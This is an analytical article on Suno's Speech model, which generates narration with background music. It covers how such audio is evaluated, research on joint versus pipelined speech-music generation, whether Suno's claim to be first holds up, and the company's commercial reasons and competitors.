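The Dutch recording that Digimuziek called a disaster is a single track, on a page partly written by a chatbot. A comparable model does make more errors in some languages. *MiDashengLM-Gen* reports error rates of 2.4% for English, 13.2% for Russian and 16.5% for Japanese, and attributes the higher rates to scarce training speech. But German had about as little training speech as Japanese, and its error rate was only 4.4%. Dutch is much closer to German than to Japanese, so scarcity alone doesn't explain the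 problems the blogger heard very well.

Digimuziek also reports that many users complain about the quality of v6, but names none of them. The complaints would be relevant to Speech only if it shares parts with v6, and Suno has not said that it does.

### What the usual measures capture

Word error rate (WER) measures whether the voice spoke the script. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, and researchers compare the transcript with the script:

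WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the script

The first 20 words of the lighthouse story end at "window". If the transcript has "fifteen" instead of "fifty" and leaves out "had", the WER is (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 20 = 10%. Added words also count as errors, so a bad enough recording can score above 100%. For songs, researchers often count phonemes, the individual sounds in words, instead of whole words.

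The transcription software itself makes mistakes, especially when there is music. *YuE* (2025), which describes an open song generator, treats 20% as a fairly low WER for songs. Its researchers did not trust the software to judge the lyrics in their main experiments, so they asked people to do it. A WER is therefore more useful for comparing two systems on the same scripts than for estimating how many words a listener would miss.

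WER also doesn't measure delivery. A narrator could switch to an Australian accent halfway through, pause for 14 seconds after "fifty", and still score a perfect 0%, so WER would not detect either of the faults Brody admits.

Listeners can rate the delivery, usually by scoring each recording from 1 to 5 or choosing between two recordings. They can also judge whether the music suits the words, but only if the researchers ask them to. A recording may get a high rating for "overall quality" because the voice is beautiful, even if the music doesn't suit the story.

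Automatic scores are cheaper. Fréchet audio distance (FAD) compares a collection of generated recordings with a collection of real ones. A neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers. If *μ* is a collection's average list and *Σ* is its covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together, then

FAD = |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|² + tr(*Σ*₁ + *Σ*₂ − 2(*Σ*₁*Σ*₂)^½),

where tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares the averages and the second compares the variation. A lower score means the collections are more alike. But FAD describes a whole collection, so it can't show whether the piano suits one particular bedtime story.

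The CLAP score measures how well a recording matches its written description. It uses neural networks to turn the sound and the text into lists of numbers that software can compare. If the description asks for soft piano, a recording with soft piano should score well. A fade in the piano as the narrator reaches the word "quiet" would hardly affect the score, because the description doesn't mention it.

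*YuE* compared such scores with the preferences of 40 listeners by calculating correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. FAD's correlation with preferences about the quality of the voice was only −0.11. A useful FAD would have a strongly negative correlation, since lower scores are better. CLAP should have correlated positively with how well songs followed their lyrics, but its correlation was −0.25. *YuE* also tested four automatic scores for audio aesthetics. The best of these had a correlation of 0.35 with preferences about whether the voice and accompaniment suited each other, enough to account for about 12% of the variation. Even that score is a poor guide to how well a voice and its music fit together, which is the quality that Suno advertises.

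### Speech with music: a joint model against a pipeline

*Dasheng AudioGen* (2026), by researchers at Xiaomi and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has the closest test to the one Speech needs. Their model uses flow matching to generate ten-second clips that can contain speech, music and sound effects together. They trained it on 77,000 hours of audio, a quarter of which was speech with music. Its prompt has separate fields for the script, the speaker's style, the music and the surroundings.

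For comparison, the researchers built a pipeline in which Qwen3-TTS generated the voice and MusicGen the music. They started the two tracks at the same moment and mixed them. The paper describes no ducking and no matching of loudness. The test used 2,620 English clips of speech with music and 3,838 of speech alone:

| Clips | Measure | Joint model | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech with music | WER | 22.0% | 24.3% |
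| Speech with music | FAD | 1.70 | 9.55 |
| Speech alone | WER | 23.0% | 13.1% |
| Speech alone | FAD | 1.76 | 8.46 |

On speech with music, the joint model does better than the pipeline on both measures. Its lower WER doesn't come from a clearer voice, because the pipeline made far fewer errors on speech alone. The pipeline fell behind because mixing in the music raised its WER by about 8.7 percentage points, from the 15.6% that Qwen3-TTS had on the same scripts without music. Ducking would have to remove only 2.4 of those points, a little over a quarter, for the pipeline to match the joint model's WER.

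The clips with sound effects also point to poor mixing. The pipeline's WER was 62.1% with speech, music and effects together, but 14.9% for its TTS model alone. An editor who heard that mix would turn the effects down. The researchers reasonably attribute the errors to a lack of coordination between the models, but adjusting the volume can supply part of that coordination.

The difference in FAD is even weaker evidence of how well the voice and music fit together, though it looks much more impressive, because it is almost as large on speech alone. The researchers kept the test clips out of training, but the clips came from the same large collection as the joint model's training data. The joint model had therefore learned what such recordings sound like, including their room noise and interference, while the pipeline's TTS model produced clean studio speech.

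Twenty audio professionals also rated a sample of the clips. For speech with music, they rated the joint model's overall quality significantly higher than the pipeline's and not significantly different from that of real recordings. However, they were told to treat realism as a core criterion, and they also preferred the joint model for speech alone, so some of their preference must come from something other than the match between voice and music.

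The test shows that a joint model can beat a pipeline that mixes speech and music carelessly, but not whether one can beat a pipeline with ordinary ducking, which lowers the music during speech. Ten seconds is also too short to show whether music can follow a story.

Joint models have since become much better at pronunciation. *MiDashengLM-Gen*, from an overlapping team, reports a WER of 2.8% on a standard English test, where Dasheng AudioGen scored 12.2% and Qwen3-TTS 1.2%. The new model also conveyed emotion well when the script was emotional. Software recognised sadness in 96% of its sad readings, against 68% for the best specialised TTS model in the comparison. When the words gave no clue to the emotion, the new model's figure fell to 52%. All of these tests used speech without music, and the paper tests no pipeline. The model's clips stop at 20 seconds, slightly too short for the lighthouse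 story.

Qiang and colleagues found that training one model on speech, music and sound effects made its speech more expressive than training on speech alone. This benefit comes from learning from several kinds of sound, so a model could have it while still generating the voice and the music separately.

### Songs: one mixed stream or two linked ones

Research on songs offers more careful comparisons, but they cover a narrower choice, because the main designs all use one system to generate the voice and accompaniment together. The system predicts either codec tokens for the finished mix or separate token streams for the voice and accompaniment, each dependent on the other.

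In *SongGen*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on about 2,000 hours of song clips and tried several arrangements of the tokens. When the model predicted only the mix, the singing was often unclear. The researchers think this is because the accompaniment is louder and steadier, so the model learns it more easily and learns the voice less well. When they trained the model to predict the voice's tokens separately as well as the mix's, the words became clearer and the voice and accompaniment fit together better. The finished model still produced a single stream.

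Their best two-stream version predicts the accompaniment and then the voice for each fiftieth of a second, so it can fit the voice to the accompaniment at that instant. Compared with the improved single stream, it had slightly better vocals and slightly worse harmony between voice and accompaniment. Listeners rated the two almost equally overall, at 3.95 and 3.96 out of 5.

*LeVo* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. A large language model predicts tokens for the mix, which serve as a plan for melody, rhythm and tempo. A smaller network uses that plan to predict the voice and the accompaniment in parallel, and a decoder turns these separate streams into sound. The researchers trained the system on two million songs, then removed the separate streams to see what they contributed. Ten music professionals rated the results.

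| System | What it predicts | Phoneme errors | Harmony (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SongGen | Mix only | 51.8% | 3.39 |
| SongGen | Mix, with extra training on the voice | 40.6% | 4.01 |
| SongGen | Two alternating streams | 39.5% | 3.82 |
| LeVo | Mix only | 11.0% | 3.84 |
| LeVo | Mix, then two streams | 7.2% | 3.90 |

The systems differ in data, size and test songs, so only rows from the same system are comparable. In both systems, treating the voice separately reduces errors, but the effect on harmony is less consistent. SongGen's single stream scored higher on harmony when the model received a three-second sample of a singer to imitate, but without the sample the scores were closer, at 3.87 and 3.83.

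*YuE* helps explain the errors by showing that a codec can lose words before the language model predicts anything. Its researchers passed 1,000 songs through a codec and compared transcripts from before and after. When the accompaniment was about 8 dB stronger than the voice, the codec raised the WER of the mix by more than 20 percentage points. For voices that software had already separated from their accompaniment, the increase was less than 10 points.

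The researchers also trained two small versions of YuE on the same data. The version with separate streams had a training loss about 0.4 lower, so it predicted its next token more accurately. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a token for a voice alone is probably easier to predict than one for a voice and a band, and the version with separate streams has to predict twice as many tokens for each second of music. The researchers didn't have listeners compare the two versions.

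The more recent *LeVo 2* (2026) again plans the whole song with tokens for the mix, then predicts the voice and accompaniment in parallel. If Suno does something similar in Speech, the narration could both be clear and match the music well.

Two of these studies tested Suno's own song models. In SongGen's listening test, Suno scored 4.33 for harmony, close to the 4.47 for real songs. Lei and colleagues tested version 4.5 in May 2025, and it had the best harmony and overall ratings of any system tested. But its phoneme error rate was 21.6%, three times LeVo's, and it was rated lower for following the lyrics. These models fit a voice to music very well but were less accurate with the words. Suno has since released newer models, and Speech may not share this weakness.

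### Does the benefit carry over from singing to narration?

Joint generation prevents fewer obvious mistakes in narration than in songs, because singers have to follow the beat and the key and narrators don't. If a song's accompaniment is a quarter of a second late or a semitone too high, almost anyone can hear that something is wrong. A narrated line such as "Tonight she stopped at fifty" can begin anywhere in the bar, and television documentaries have long put separately recorded music under narration without bothering their audiences.

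Misheard words are a bigger problem in narration because the listener needs them to follow the story, so the lower phoneme errors of separate streams are more useful there than in songs. But a good mix puts the narrator at least 10 LU above the music, whereas *YuE* found its largest losses in songs where the voice was much weaker than the accompaniment. A codec should therefore lose fewer words from a well-balanced story, even when speech and music share a single stream.

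A joint model could also make use of the flexible timing of speech. Unlike a singer, a narrator can wait two more seconds before the last line without upsetting the music. The model could lengthen the pause before "She curled up on the stair" so that the sentence begins on a new chord, an adjustment that an editor would otherwise make by hand. No published test shows that Speech or any similar model does this reliably. Used badly, the same flexibility produces the dramatic pauses that Brody mentions.

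The benefit of joint generation probably depends on what people make. A hype speech over stadium drums has a strong beat, so a shout that lands just before the drums come in can sound like a mistake. Bad timing can also stand out in poems with a regular metre. In a meditation over slow, sustained chords, most listeners would struggle to tell good timing from bad.

### An experiment that would settle the question

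A fair test would compare three ways of making the same track:

- **Joint:** one model generates the voice and music together.
- **Independent:** a TTS model reads the script, and a music generator receives only the description of the music.
- **Voice first:** a TTS model reads the script, and the music generator receives the finished recording of the voice.

The last version matters because, by the earlier probability argument, a pipeline can in principle match a joint model if its music depends on its voice. All three versions would use the same scripts, including stories, poems, meditations and pep talks of at least a minute. The TTS model would imitate the joint model's voice from a short sample to keep the narrator the same.

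The experimenters would set every narrator 10 LU louder than the music and every finished track to the same loudness. This would remove the main weakness of the Dasheng AudioGen comparison. They would need separate stems, so an open model with two streams would be easier to test than Speech. They could also repeat the test with each system's own balance, since a user who never edits the mix benefits from a model that balances it well.

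Listeners would hear the versions in random order, without knowing which system made them and without having read the script. They would say which track they preferred and, separately, which one had music that better suited the words. Other listeners would hear only one version of each story and answer questions about the plot, to show whether the music had drowned out anything important.

The experiment needs enough judgements to distinguish a small preference from chance. *YuE2* (2026) compares a newer song generator with six commercial systems. The generator's overall preference share was 48.0% across about 1,260 judgements, with a 95% confidence interval from 43.8% to 52.2%. If judgements of narration varied as much, the experiment would need about 1,800 for each pair of methods, for example from 30 listeners judging 60 scripts each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference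 of 55% to 45%.

An easier way to test only how well the voice and music match is to swap the music between two readings of the same story. The experimenters generate both readings with a joint model and choose versions of nearly equal length. The voices and piano parts are as good as before, but each voice now has music that the model made for a different reading. If listeners can't tell the swapped tracks from the originals, the model's coordination is too slight to matter. Someone could try this on Speech by using software to separate the voice from the piano, but traces of the old piano left in the voice track would clash with the new one and make the swapped tracks sound worse than they should.

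In the full experiment, joint generation would show a clear advantage in quality only if it beat both independent tools and the voice-first pipeline. If the pipeline did equally well, producers could use it to get the same match between voice and music and still keep their stems. Joint generation would be most likely to beat the pipeline on scripts where the narrator has to respond to the music.

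## Is Speech the first model to generate voice and music together?

In Suno's launch post, Brody called Speech the "first audio model that generates voice and music together", with both in a single track. In its release notes, Suno called it "the first model to create a speech and its soundtrack together, in one take".

The launch post uses the word "voice", which includes singing, so its claim covers every song generator, including Suno's own. The release notes use "a speech", which excludes singing. But unlike the launch post, they don't limit the claim to audio models, so it also covers video models that generate sound along with the picture. Suno may have meant that Speech was the first model built for this purpose, or the first that ordinary people could use, although neither text includes these qualifications.

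Both versions of the claim are wrong if read literally. At least one earlier model put a spoken voice and music into the same recording in 2025, and by May 2026 two others let users specify both the voice and the music. Suno has a better case for a narrower claim about the product.

### Singing, and songs that talk

Suno's history contradicts the launch post's wording. In early September 2023, the company released Chirp v1, which made music with vocals from lyrics and a description of the style, according to The Decoder's *Suno AI's new text-to-music model generates impressive songs*. Users could type the lyrics or have ChatGPT write them. Speech follows nearly the same procedure, with a narrator instead of a singer.

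Chirp wasn't the first either. Jukebox, a model OpenAI released in 2020, could already generate a voice and music together. *Deep Generative Multimedia Children's Literature* (2022) describes video stories narrated by a TTS model, with AI-generated music, some of it from Jukebox. Jukebox had no setting to leave out the singing, so the project needed another model to remove it.

Generating vocals and accompaniment together was once an advance in song generation. According to *Seed-Music* (2024), which describes a song generator from ByteDance, the older method was to generate the two separately and then mix them. But song generators had moved past that method years before Speech. Brody works for a company that sells a song generator, so he almost certainly meant a speaking voice.

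Song generators could sometimes produce speech before Speech was released. Suno users asked for spoken word, an established style, in the description or with a bracketed tag among the lyrics. When this worked, they got a voice speaking over original music, as Speech now produces. But the tags were unofficial, and a model trained to sing could start singing partway through. Nobody appears to have measured how often such tracks stayed spoken, and rap makes the line between speech and song hard to draw.

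### VoiceLDM: a voice and its surroundings

Bark, Suno's open model from April 2023, could put speech and music in one clip but gave users little control over the combination. Later that year, *VoiceLDM* (Lee, Yeon and colleagues, 2023) described a model that takes two prompts, one with the script and one describing the setting, so users can control the words and the surrounding sounds separately. Earlier models that generated sound from a description tended to produce babble if the description mentioned someone speaking.

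VoiceLDM uses one diffusion model to generate a voice and the sounds around it together. CLAP, the pair of networks behind the CLAP score, turns the description into a list of 512 numbers. Another network encodes the script and stretches the encoding to fit the clip. Guided by the description and the script, the diffusion model then removes noise from a compressed ten-second clip in 100 steps.

The user can also adjust how strongly each prompt guides the result. Let *e*(*d*, *s*) be the noise the network predicts from the description *d* and the script *s*, and let ∅ stand for a missing prompt. At each step the software uses

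*e*(*d*, *s*) + *a*[*e*(*d*, ∅) − *e*(∅, ∅)] + *b*[*e*(∅, *s*) − *e*(∅, ∅)]

Each bracket is the difference that one prompt makes, and the strengths *a* and *b* amplify it. With both at 7, the larger version of the model had a WER of 13.1%. With *a* = 9 and *b* = 5, which favours the surroundings, the WER rose to 18.5%. With *a* = 5 and *b* = 9, it fell to 12.4%, but the sound matched its description less well. Suno has not described a control like this for Speech.

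Lee and colleagues also report that the model's speech was easier to transcribe than the real recordings in the test, which had a WER of 21.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the reference transcripts came from one version of the speech recogniser Whisper and the scores from another. The figure for real recordings therefore measures how much the two versions' transcripts of noisy audio differed.

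VoiceLDM is a weaker precedent for music. The paper mentions speech with sound effects, singing and whispering, but it doesn't mention narration over music or report a test of it. The training data makes it plausible that the model could generate, for example, a man speaking over soft piano. For about half of the clips from one collection of read sentences, the researchers mixed in a random recording without speech, 4 to 20 dB quieter than the voice. Some of those recordings came from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips that includes a lot of music.

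### Narration with music before October 2026

Higgs Audio V2 is a clear counterexample. The American company Boson AI released it openly in 2025 and has since renamed it. The model's documentation, *Higgs TTS 2*, lists "simultaneous generation of speech and background music" among its abilities. Higgs is a language model that predicts codec tokens, and its codec was trained on speech, music and other sounds together, so a single process generates both the voice and the music. The user supplies the script and can describe the voice or provide a recording to imitate.

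Control over the music was much cruder. zachzzc's *Fix example*, a code change to a public Higgs demo, includes a sample script that requests background music with a tag. Its description calls the feature experimental and warns that users may need several attempts. The documentation gives no way to choose the music's style. Higgs therefore fits the wording of Suno's release notes, but unlike Speech, it didn't let people describe both the voice and the music.

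A model from inclusionAI, an AI group at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, did offer control over both the voice and the music. *Ming-Omni-TTS*, a page online by March 2026, presents ten examples of speech and music generated in a single channel. In each, the user enters the words, then sets the genre, mood, main instrument and theme of the music. In one example, similar to Brody's suggestions for Speech, a voice wishes someone a happy birthday over an excited disco track with a drum kit. The voice apparently comes from a sample recording, as in other examples on the page.

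The user also sets how much louder the voice is than the music, a control Suno has not described for Speech. The voice is 5 dB louder in all ten examples, so the music is fairly loud by the standards of television narration. Each script is only a sentence or two long.

inclusionAI makes its own claim to be first, for an "autoregressive" model that jointly generates speech, ambient sound and music. *Dasheng AudioGen*, from May 2026, then claims the first "non-autoregressive" model designed and tested for clips that combine intelligible speech, music and sound effects. The qualifier leaves room for BagPiper, an autoregressive model from earlier in the year that had already generated mixed audio. BagPiper needed a description of about 500 words for a ten-second clip, more than twelve times the length of the whole lighthouse story.

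Dasheng AudioGen's separate prompt fields let users specify everything that Speech takes as input. The fields also make the generated speech more accurate. On a standard test of read speech, the version with fields had a word error rate of 10.8%, compared with 52.0% for a version trained to take only one general description. A language model can also fill in the fields from a short idea, much as Suno's users can type an idea instead of a script.

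Ming-Omni-TTS and Dasheng AudioGen meet every condition in Suno's release notes. Both generate a spoken voice and its music in one process and let the user specify each. Dasheng AudioGen's output is limited to ten seconds, which is too short for most of what people would want from Speech, but Suno didn't specify a length in its claim.

### Seed Audio 1.0, the closest commercial rival

ByteDance's Seed Audio 1.0 makes longer recordings. According to ByteDance's *From Speech to Audio Creation* (2026), the model generates speech, sound effects, ambience and other sounds in one framework, for up to two minutes at a time, and can then extend the recording. A language model plans the scene and a diffusion model produces the sound. Users can specify, to the nearest tenth of a second, when a line of dialogue starts. An editor who knew the piano's timing in advance could use this to place the last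 sentence of the lighthouse story.

The post mentions music only once, among the sounds that ByteDance plans to give users finer control over. This suggests that the model already produced music, but companies that sell access to it provide clearer evidence. Segmind's *Seed Audio 1.0* dates the release to 23 June 2026, more than three months before Speech, and includes the prompts it used. One was for a 30-second lamp advertisement with a warm female narrator, café noise and background music that swells before the last line. Another was for a podcast introduction over a lo-fi hip-hop beat. The model returned each as a single file without stems.

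Morphic's *Audio generation*, from a platform for people who make videos and other media, also describes Seed Audio as producing voice, music and effects together from one prompt. Both companies profit when customers use the model, so their praise for its sound deserves little weight. But they have less reason to invent its basic functions, because any customer could check them.

Seed Audio is also a counterexample to a narrower version of Suno's claim. IT之家 called Speech the first end-to-end "closed-source" model to produce a reading and original background music in one pass. "Closed-source" excludes Higgs and Ming-Omni-TTS, which people can download, but not Seed Audio, which ByteDance sells as a service. "End-to-end" might exclude Seed Audio, because a language model plans each scene before the diffusion model starts. But Suno's song generator also works this way, and Speech may too.

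### Video models

Video generators also call the release notes' wording into question. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, generates video with dialogue, sound effects and music from a written prompt. A user could have asked it for a narrator over soft piano and ignored the images, though each clip would have lasted only a few seconds.

*Seedance 2.0* (2026), which describes ByteDance's video model, compares the sound of several such systems. The closest test to narration covers voices whose speaker is off screen. Seedance 2.0 scored 3.75 for both audio quality and synchronisation with the picture, and 3.88 for following the prompt. Kling 3.0 and Seedance 1.5 Pro both scored 2.50 for synchronisation. Veo 3.1, the successor to Veo 3, had its best audio result in Spanish, with 3.83 for following the prompt but only about 2.7 to 3.0 for quality and synchronisation.

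ByteDance tested its own model against competitors, so the ranking is less informative than the fact that several video models could already generate narration. The paper also reports good results for singing, rap and instrumental music, with melodies that suited the prompt. But a score for an off-screen voice doesn't show whether music played under it or whether the two fitted together.

Video models matter more to the question of whether Speech was the first consumer product of its kind. ByteDance put Seedance 2.0 in CapCut, its popular video-editing app, months before Suno released Speech. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, the model generates stereo dialogue, effects and background audio at the same time as the video. So CapCut users could probably get a voice with background music from one prompt, but as the soundtrack to a video clip rather than as a finished piece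 of audio.

### What Suno can still claim

None of the earlier models specialised in narration with music. Boson AI presented it as an unusual ability of a TTS model, and inclusionAI as one function among many. Dasheng AudioGen and Seed Audio generate whole scenes, with thunder and footsteps as well as voices. Speech takes a text, a voice and a musical style, and Suno promotes it only for narration with music. If "first" means the first model built specifically to speak over an original score, none of the earlier systems described here disproves Suno's claim.

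But outsiders can't confirm that reading, because Suno has not said whether Speech is a separate model. If it is v6 with a different input form, Suno built a new feature for narration rather than a new model. A claim to be the first to do this at length is equally hard to check, because Seed Audio could already generate two minutes at a time and Suno has published no limit for Speech.

Suno has the strongest case for being first if only consumer products count. Higgs had a public web demo, but its background music was experimental and often took several attempts. ByteDance sold Seed Audio through BytePlus, its cloud service for businesses, and Segmind's article includes code for software developers. Morphic is closer to a consumer product because its customers can type a prompt without programming, but it serves people making media projects. Suno added narration with original music to an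 app that millions of people already used to make songs for fun, and included it in the free plan.

Speech was therefore probably the first dedicated tool of this kind in a mass-market audio app. Confirming this would require checking every such app released before October 2026, including those in China, where ByteDance, Ant Group and Xiaomi had developed models that could have powered such a tool.

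## Why is a music company moving into spoken audio?

Suno says it is moving into spoken audio because people enjoy making things, and has given no commercial reason. In the launch post, Brody wrote that people find fulfilment in turning an idea into music, a story or art. He called this "creative entertainment" and predicted that it would define the next wave of consumer technology. He added that music would remain central to Suno, but that the company's vision had always included other forms of expression.

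"Always" overstates Suno's history with spoken audio. Suno did release Bark, which could generate speech, before it had a song app. But in June 2026, Shulman described the founding idea in *The Next Chapter for Suno* as letting more people experience the joy of making music, and he used almost the same words when he introduced v6 in September. In May, he told Sequoia Capital that one of the company's values was "we're just a music company". When his interviewer asked what was ahead, he talked about making music more social and more personal but didn't mention spoken audio. Testers had access to Speech about four months later.

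### Making things for their own sake

Shulman explained creative entertainment more fully than Brody did in that interview. People cook at home even though a restaurant would serve them a better meal, he said, because they enjoy both the cooking and the eating. He thinks programmers enjoy Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for the same reason. He had made two songs with his five-year-old the day before, and didn't mind that almost nobody else would want to hear them.

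His main evidence is that 90% of the people who use Suno on a given day make something. That separates Suno from a streaming service, where nearly everyone only listens. But the figure excludes everyone who didn't use Suno that day, so it can't show whether people keep enjoying Suno after the first few songs.

Suno's investors make the same argument. Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures, who makes songs for her son, called it "single-player creation and consumption" in an interview with Lazarus (2026), in *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music*. USV, another investor, wrote that people on Suno create for the joy of it. Both firms profit if the idea catches on, so their agreement adds little support for it.

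The lighthouse story fits the definition well, since a parent makes it for one child and doesn't plan to publish it. People make podcast introductions and advertisements to use elsewhere, so those fit poorly. This may be why Brody's post leaves out commercial narration.

### Shulman's earlier choice of music over speech

Shulman told Sequoia Capital that many people had advised the founders against starting a music company, because speech was a big market with plenty of business uses and music was a difficult industry. The founders chose music anyway because they were staying up late playing with their own music generator.

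Suno Speech doesn't really reverse that decision, because Shulman had turned down the business market for speech, and Brody offers the product to people who want to amuse themselves or their friends. TBPN Digest's *Suno CEO Mikey Shulman* (2026), a machine-written summary of a March interview and therefore a weak source, reports that Shulman was also turning down deals with advertising agencies to concentrate on consumers.

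His views on background music are harder to reconcile with the new product. He told Sequoia Capital that choosing songs over background music was one of Suno's most contrarian decisions, and that he didn't want music to be "forever a background thing". Brody describes Speech as spoken audio set to "original background music", and the piano under the lighthouse story supports the narrator.

Shulman's reason for preferring songs also applies to speech, however. He said that a song tells a story and that the human voice moves people in a way instruments alone do not. Speech also has a story and a voice, though the music matters less.

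### The products that led to Speech

Suno released products for casual users and for musicians throughout 2026. It rarely labels a product as being for one group or the other, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on the features and the plans that include them.

| 2026 | Product | Who can use it | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Voices | Paying users; limited free version since August | Both |
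| July | Songs in iMessage | iPhone users with the app | Casual users |
| August | Studio 2.0 | Premier subscribers | Musicians |
| September | v6 and v6-wild | Paying users | Both, especially musicians |
| September | v6-mini | Everyone | Casual users |
| October | Speech | Everyone | Casual users |
| October | Shared workspaces | Pro and Premier subscribers | Musicians |
| October | Connector for Claude and ChatGPT | All plans, by early-access sign-up | Both |
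| November | Daily Song Challenge | Everyone, on phones | Casual users |

On 27 March Suno released Voices, which lets users make songs in their own voice, and Custom Models, which adapt Suno's song model to a subscriber's catalogue. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v5.5 AI model with voice capture and personalization features* reports that Suno aimed the release at first-time creators and working professionals. On 7 August Suno brought Voices to phones and let free users try it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno brings its voice clone tool to iOS and Android*.

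Suno's iMessage feature is the closest forerunner of Speech. A user types a prompt or records a voice memo in a conversation, and Suno turns it into a song to send to the other person. Mendes, in *Suno now lets iPhone users generate songs directly in iMessage*, notes that both people need the app, which is inconvenient for them but gives Suno a way to find new users. Suno's staff used Speech similarly, to turn friends' texts into dramatic readings.

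Studio 2.0 is for people who already know how to produce music. It lets them edit individual notes, add audio effects and export every track separately, according to Music Week's *Suno launches Studio 2.0 with MIDI support and AI chat bar*. Shulman said the v6 family was for professionals, emerging creators and music lovers, so Suno was still making products for musicians when it released Speech three weeks later.

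Suno has not extended Speech in any of its launches since then. It describes the connector and the daily challenge only as ways to make songs, such as a song about the user's dog made from a photo. It also added albums, with a notification to the creator's followers when one comes out, and improved the timing and editing tools in Studio. Two months is a short time, but so far Suno has treated Speech more as an experiment than as the start of a second business.

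### Suno's finances

The latest subscriber and revenue figures are from 25 February 2026, when Shulman announced 2 million paid subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno*. Annual recurring revenue is what subscriptions would bring in over a year at the current rate. Tianshi (2026), in *Suno*, a company profile for Contrary Research, gives 1 million subscribers and $200 million for November 2025. Together these figures suggest what kind of customer Suno was gaining:

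| | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 1 million | 2 million |
| Annual recurring revenue | $200 million | $300 million |
| Revenue per subscriber per month | $16.67 | $12.50 |

The second million subscribers added only $100 million a year in revenue, or $8.33 a month each. Pro, the cheapest paid plan, costs $8 to $10 a month, depending on how the subscriber pays, and Premier costs $24 to $30, so most of the new subscribers were probably on Pro. The figures are rounded, and some existing subscribers may have moved to a cheaper plan, but growth seems to have come from people who wanted to spend little, and Speech suits them better than Studio does.

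Suno raised more than $400 million at a $5.4 billion valuation on 3 June 2026, in a round led by Bond Capital, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026). Seven months earlier it had raised $250 million at a $2.45 billion valuation. The June valuation is 18 times the recurring revenue announced in February, which makes sense only if investors expect Suno to grow a great deal.

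Suno may have grown since February. Wu Martin told Lazarus in July that it was four times larger than when Menlo invested in November, but Lazarus doesn't report what she was measuring. If she meant recurring revenue, it would have reached about $800 million, yet Lazarus's article still gives $300 million.

### Competition from voice companies and large technology firms

ElevenLabs came to the same market from the speech business, adding Eleven Music in August 2025. It therefore has strong models for both the narration and the music in a Speech track. It also sells music to businesses for commercial use, whereas Suno's published plans are for individuals. In February 2026 ElevenLabs raised $500 million at an $11 billion valuation, about twice Suno's valuation in June, according to Tianshi.

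Google is closer to Suno's idea of creative entertainment. In February 2026 it added Lyria 3, a music model, to its Gemini app, where users can make 30-second tracks from text, photos or videos. In *A new way to express yourself*, Yawili and Hamed Torres (2026) wrote that the aim was fun self-expression, not a musical masterpiece. They suggested making songs about inside jokes, family memories and a pet dog. Eight months later, Suno used similar words to summarise its announcement of Speech, calling it "A new way to express yourself creatively".

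Lyria 3 Pro followed in March and makes tracks of up to three minutes. Google also has Veo, which can generate video clips with both dialogue and music, so it could build a rival to Speech from technology it already has. Shulman admitted to Sequoia Capital that Google could outspend Suno and would probably catch up on music models. He said Suno would have to compete through the experience of using its product, because a model alone may give a company little protection. If he's right, generating voice and music together won't protect Speech for long either.

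Adobe also offers voices and music, but it is a less direct competitor. Its Firefly tool fits music to a user's video, which suits someone making an advertisement better than a parent who wants a bedtime story.

### The case for Speech

Suno has publicly argued only that people will enjoy speech, so the commercial explanation here is inference. Speech gives people more occasions to open the app. Brody mentions songs for birthdays and weddings, which are infrequent, but a child may want a story every night. Suno charges by the month, so it needs subscribers to have uses for it between such events. The Daily Song Challenge looks like another attempt to get them to use the app regularly.

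Speech also suits people who have written something they don't want sung. Shulman's favourite example of Suno's music is Xania Monet, the stage name of a poet who turned a decade of her poems into songs and got a record deal. Before Speech, a poet who wanted the words spoken had to rely on unofficial tags.

Speech might make Suno less dependent on record companies, though I would put less weight on this argument.

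Suno may still share revenue from spoken audio with music rightsholders, even though a story about a lighthouse cat doesn't need a famous artist's style. Axios reports that Suno shares revenue with rightsholders on terms Brody declined to disclose. According to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026), Warner's chief executive told staff that its artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's paying subscribers. If they receive a percentage of all subscriptions, they earn money even from someone who subscribes only for bedtime stories. The background music may also come from a model that Suno trained on licensed recordings.

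Speech was probably cheap for Suno to try, which is the best argument for the move. Suno already had audio tokens that could reproduce speech, an app on millions of phones and a way to take payments. Even a modest audience could repay the cost if the model didn't need much new research.

### The case against it

Much of what Brody suggests is a joke, and a text message read over an epic score may be funny only once. According to TBPN Digest's *Suno CEO* (2025), another machine-written summary, Shulman said people come to AI music for the gimmick and stay for the joy. Subscriber growth gives his claim some support for songs, but there is no such evidence for narration. Other companies have struggled to keep a creative app going. Shulman's interviewer at Sequoia Capital pointed out that OpenAI had just shut down Sora, its video generator.

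Holt (2026), in *Suno brings its gen AI music gunk to iMessage*, suggested that people could just sing a silly song in a voice note instead. This objection is stronger for Speech. Most people can't write and record a song with a full band without Suno, but almost any parent can read 39 words aloud, and the child may well prefer the parent's voice. The reason to use Speech would then have to be the music, or voices the parent can't do.

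Suno may also be trying to do too much. Besides songs and Speech, it runs a production studio, a feed for discovering music and a short-video feature, and it has opened a waiting list for vinyl records. Each needs staff and attention. Studio has had several updates since October, while the release notes list none for Speech, so Speech may be getting too little of both.

Complaints about v6 would strengthen this objection, since unhappy song users might reasonably ask why Suno was working on bedtime stories. There is little public evidence of such complaints, since Digimuziek's report is unattributed and Suno has published no user survey. They are plausible, though, because Shulman announced that Suno would retire its older models as v6 rolled out, leaving anyone who preferred them with no alternative. Some of the anger may instead be about download limits, which Suno introduced six days before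 the launch.

Shulman said in his interview that Suno's tests of which model people prefer don't reliably predict how much users will love or use a model. So v6 could have done well in those tests and still disappointed some of Suno's regular users.

### What data would decide between them

The most useful figure would be the share of October's first-time Speech users who made another Speech track in November. A low share would support the view that Speech is a novelty. Suno should compare it with the same figure for new song users, since many people abandon any free app after trying it.

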